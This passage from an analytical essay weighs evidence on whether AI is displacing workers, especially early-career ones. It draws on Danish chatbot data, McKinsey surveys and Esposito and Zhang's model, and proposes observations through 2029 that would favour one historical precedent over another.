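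A Danish study found that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark as well, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If AI had replaced early-career workers, employment should have fallen more at the workplaces that encouraged it.

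That conclusion has limits. The data end in 2024, just as the American within-firm gap was opening and well before companies had agents that could finish a software project. The comparison would also miss any firm that stopped hiring trainees before adopting AI because it expected AI to do their work soon. Lee (2026), in *Position*, points out that firms do not adopt AI at random. They tend to use it where they expect the largest gains or because they are short of staff, so adopters may have been growing anyway, and their growth could hide some displacement.

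The content of jobs did change in Denmark. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI programmes had taken on new tasks such as checking AI output, and 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other work. This resembles the early years of electric motors in factories.

Together, the studies fit the offshoring and electricity precedents for experienced workers, who have lost very little. For beginners, the results are closer to what we would expect from the programming precedent and AI's own trend, which would so far produce the same figures.

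### What employers expected and what they did

Managers have also forecast AI's effect on their own staff numbers. In a McKinsey survey in the summer of 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) found that a year later only 14 percent reported that it had, while two-thirds reported little or no change. Yet the share expecting cuts in the next year has risen to 39 percent, while 43 percent expect little change and 10 percent expect growth.

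Taking an outside view means discounting the new forecast by the old error. If organisations again make 14 of every 32 cuts they expect, about 17 percent will report a reduction in 2027. But that correction relies on a single year, when AI agents were much weaker. The survey also counts organisations, not jobs, so a firm that lost three posts counts as much as one that lost three thousand. Managers who leave vacancies open may not describe that as a cut caused by AI, although most of the effect on beginners seems to have come through unfilled vacancies.

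Similar forecasts have been wrong before. According to R Street, the AI expert Ethan Mollick bet the economist Rob Seamans in 2016 that robots would take half of warehouse jobs within ten years, leaving about 450,000. The industry now employs about 1.8 million, four times the forecast, probably because online shopping grew so much. The bet comes from a list of failed predictions, so it doesn't show how often such forecasts fail.

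### Why losses can appear before new jobs do

Some economists accept that beginners are losing jobs to AI but still expect total employment to recover. Esposito and Zhang argue that technology removes work from existing activities and creates work in new ones, and that the removal appears in official statistics sooner. A firm that already has customers and a support desk can automate the desk within months, and the lost jobs appear in the next payroll return. Someone who uses the same AI to start a company has to build a product, find buyers and survive for a while before hiring anyone.

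They illustrate this with the spread of computers. Between 1978 and 1998, American firms founded before 1978 lost a net 5.7 million jobs. Firms that opened in 1978 or later employed 45.7 million people in 1998, or 42 percent of the total. Industries more exposed to automation patents lost jobs at older firms first. By 1982, an industry with exposure one standard deviation above average had lost an extra 5 percent of its original employment at older firms, and newer firms had made up less than one percentage point of that. By 1998, the extra loss was 9.4 points, and newer firms had made up 5.9.

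The estimated recovery of 5.9 points is much less certain than the loss, because its standard error is larger than the estimate itself. New firms also open in every decade, so computers did not necessarily create their 45.7 million jobs.

Esposito and Zhang then built a model of an economy in which AI becomes 50 percent more efficient.

- If the improvement arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent immediately and recover in about three years.
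- If it spreads over seven years, hours dip by only 0.23 percent, reach their lowest point in the fourth year and recover in the seventh.
- If the statistics pick up new work one to three years late, the 0.23 percent dip looks like 0.6 to 1 percent, and the recovery can seem to take almost 12 years.

American payrolls show no sudden drop, which rules out the sudden version. The data cannot distinguish the gradual version from no effect at all, as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge, and a larger, permanent loss could also begin with figures like these. If a forecaster thinks the present figures had a 50 percent chance of appearing if the slow precedents are the right guide, and a 40 percent chance if AI's own trend is, then starting from equal weights, the forecaster should shift only to about 56 percent for the slow precedents and 44 percent for AI's own trend.

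The model follows the precedent of factories installing motors, in that it assumes AI improves once, over about seven years, and then stops. If capability keeps rising as fast as AI time horizons have, a new round of losses could begin before the jobs from the last round appear. Optimists can also answer any bad figure by saying that the new jobs are on their way, so the argument is testable only if they say when those jobs should arrive.

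Some signs of new work appear outside the payroll figures. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies in which the number of new firms rose by 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI helps most with starting a business, and one of them also found growth in employment and pay. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, more than the net gain in private payroll jobs, though most such businesses are part-time and nobody knows how many AI helped create. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* explains that work created by new technologies is hard to capture in official data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that most research had looked for lost jobs and very little had looked for new ones, which biases the published evidence towards losses.

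### Observations that would separate the classes by 2029

In March 2026 Peter Orszag, who runs the investment bank Lazard, bet that AI's effect on the labour market, small so far, would grow over the next five years (The Hamilton Project, *Event recap—AI + work*, 2026). Supporters of nearly every precedent could agree with him. A more useful test would use outcomes that are likely under some precedents but not others.

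| Observation over the next two or three years | Precedent it would favour |
|---|---|
| Firms resume hiring beginners in exposed jobs, although AI keeps improving | Offshoring |
| The number of software developers keeps rising while jobs limited to coding shrink | Programming languages |
| Companies deploy agents widely but still have people check nearly every result | Self-driving cars |
| Most workers use AI, but for a small part of the day, and firms keep their old procedures | Electricity and computers |
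| The employment gap spreads from workers in their early twenties to those in their thirties and forties | AI's own trend |

The age pattern is the quickest to check because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and AI exposure using ADP's data. If the employment gap exists because AI replaces textbook knowledge, better models should eventually affect people with five or ten years of experience too. If the gap stayed limited to the youngest workers through several more generations of models, that would suggest that experience protects people. If it closed as interest rates fell, AI would look like a minor cause.

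The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that software developer jobs will grow 10 percent by 2035, which at a steady pace implies about 1.77 million developers in 2028, up from 1.72 million in 2025. A count well above that would support the view that cheaper software creates more work for people. A fall of 10 or 15 percent, without a recession, would be the first clear break in the programming precedent since the dot-com bust.

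Total white-collar employment should distinguish the extreme forecasts from the rest. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, which Jassem (2026) summarises in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, the number of jobs would fall by about 1.6 million a year, compared with about 200,000 a year recently. Because the losses would build up gradually, a modest fall in 2027 wouldn't refute the scenario, but one in 2028 would make it very unlikely.

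The economists in the March 2026 survey expected workers to use generative AI in 24 percent of working hours in 2030. If use passed that level by 2028, it would be evidence against slow adoption, particularly if firms were also redesigning jobs around AI. The share of AI agents' work that people still check would be just as informative, but no official survey seems to measure it.

Repeating the Danish study with data from 2025 to 2028 would do the most to settle whether AI is causing the loss of jobs for beginners. The original compared users and non-users of chatbots, but a new one could compare firms that give agents whole tasks with similar firms that don't, and track whom each hires. AI would be the most likely cause if beginners disappeared mainly from the firms with agents, whereas an equal loss at both would mean forecasters had to look again at interest rates, remote work and the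 supply of graduates.

A recession would complicate all of these comparisons, because firms would cut office jobs whatever AI could do. The recovery might provide a test, since firms usually hire again when demand returns. If sales recovered but office jobs did not, over-hiring and expensive borrowing would no longer be convincing explanations for the job losses.
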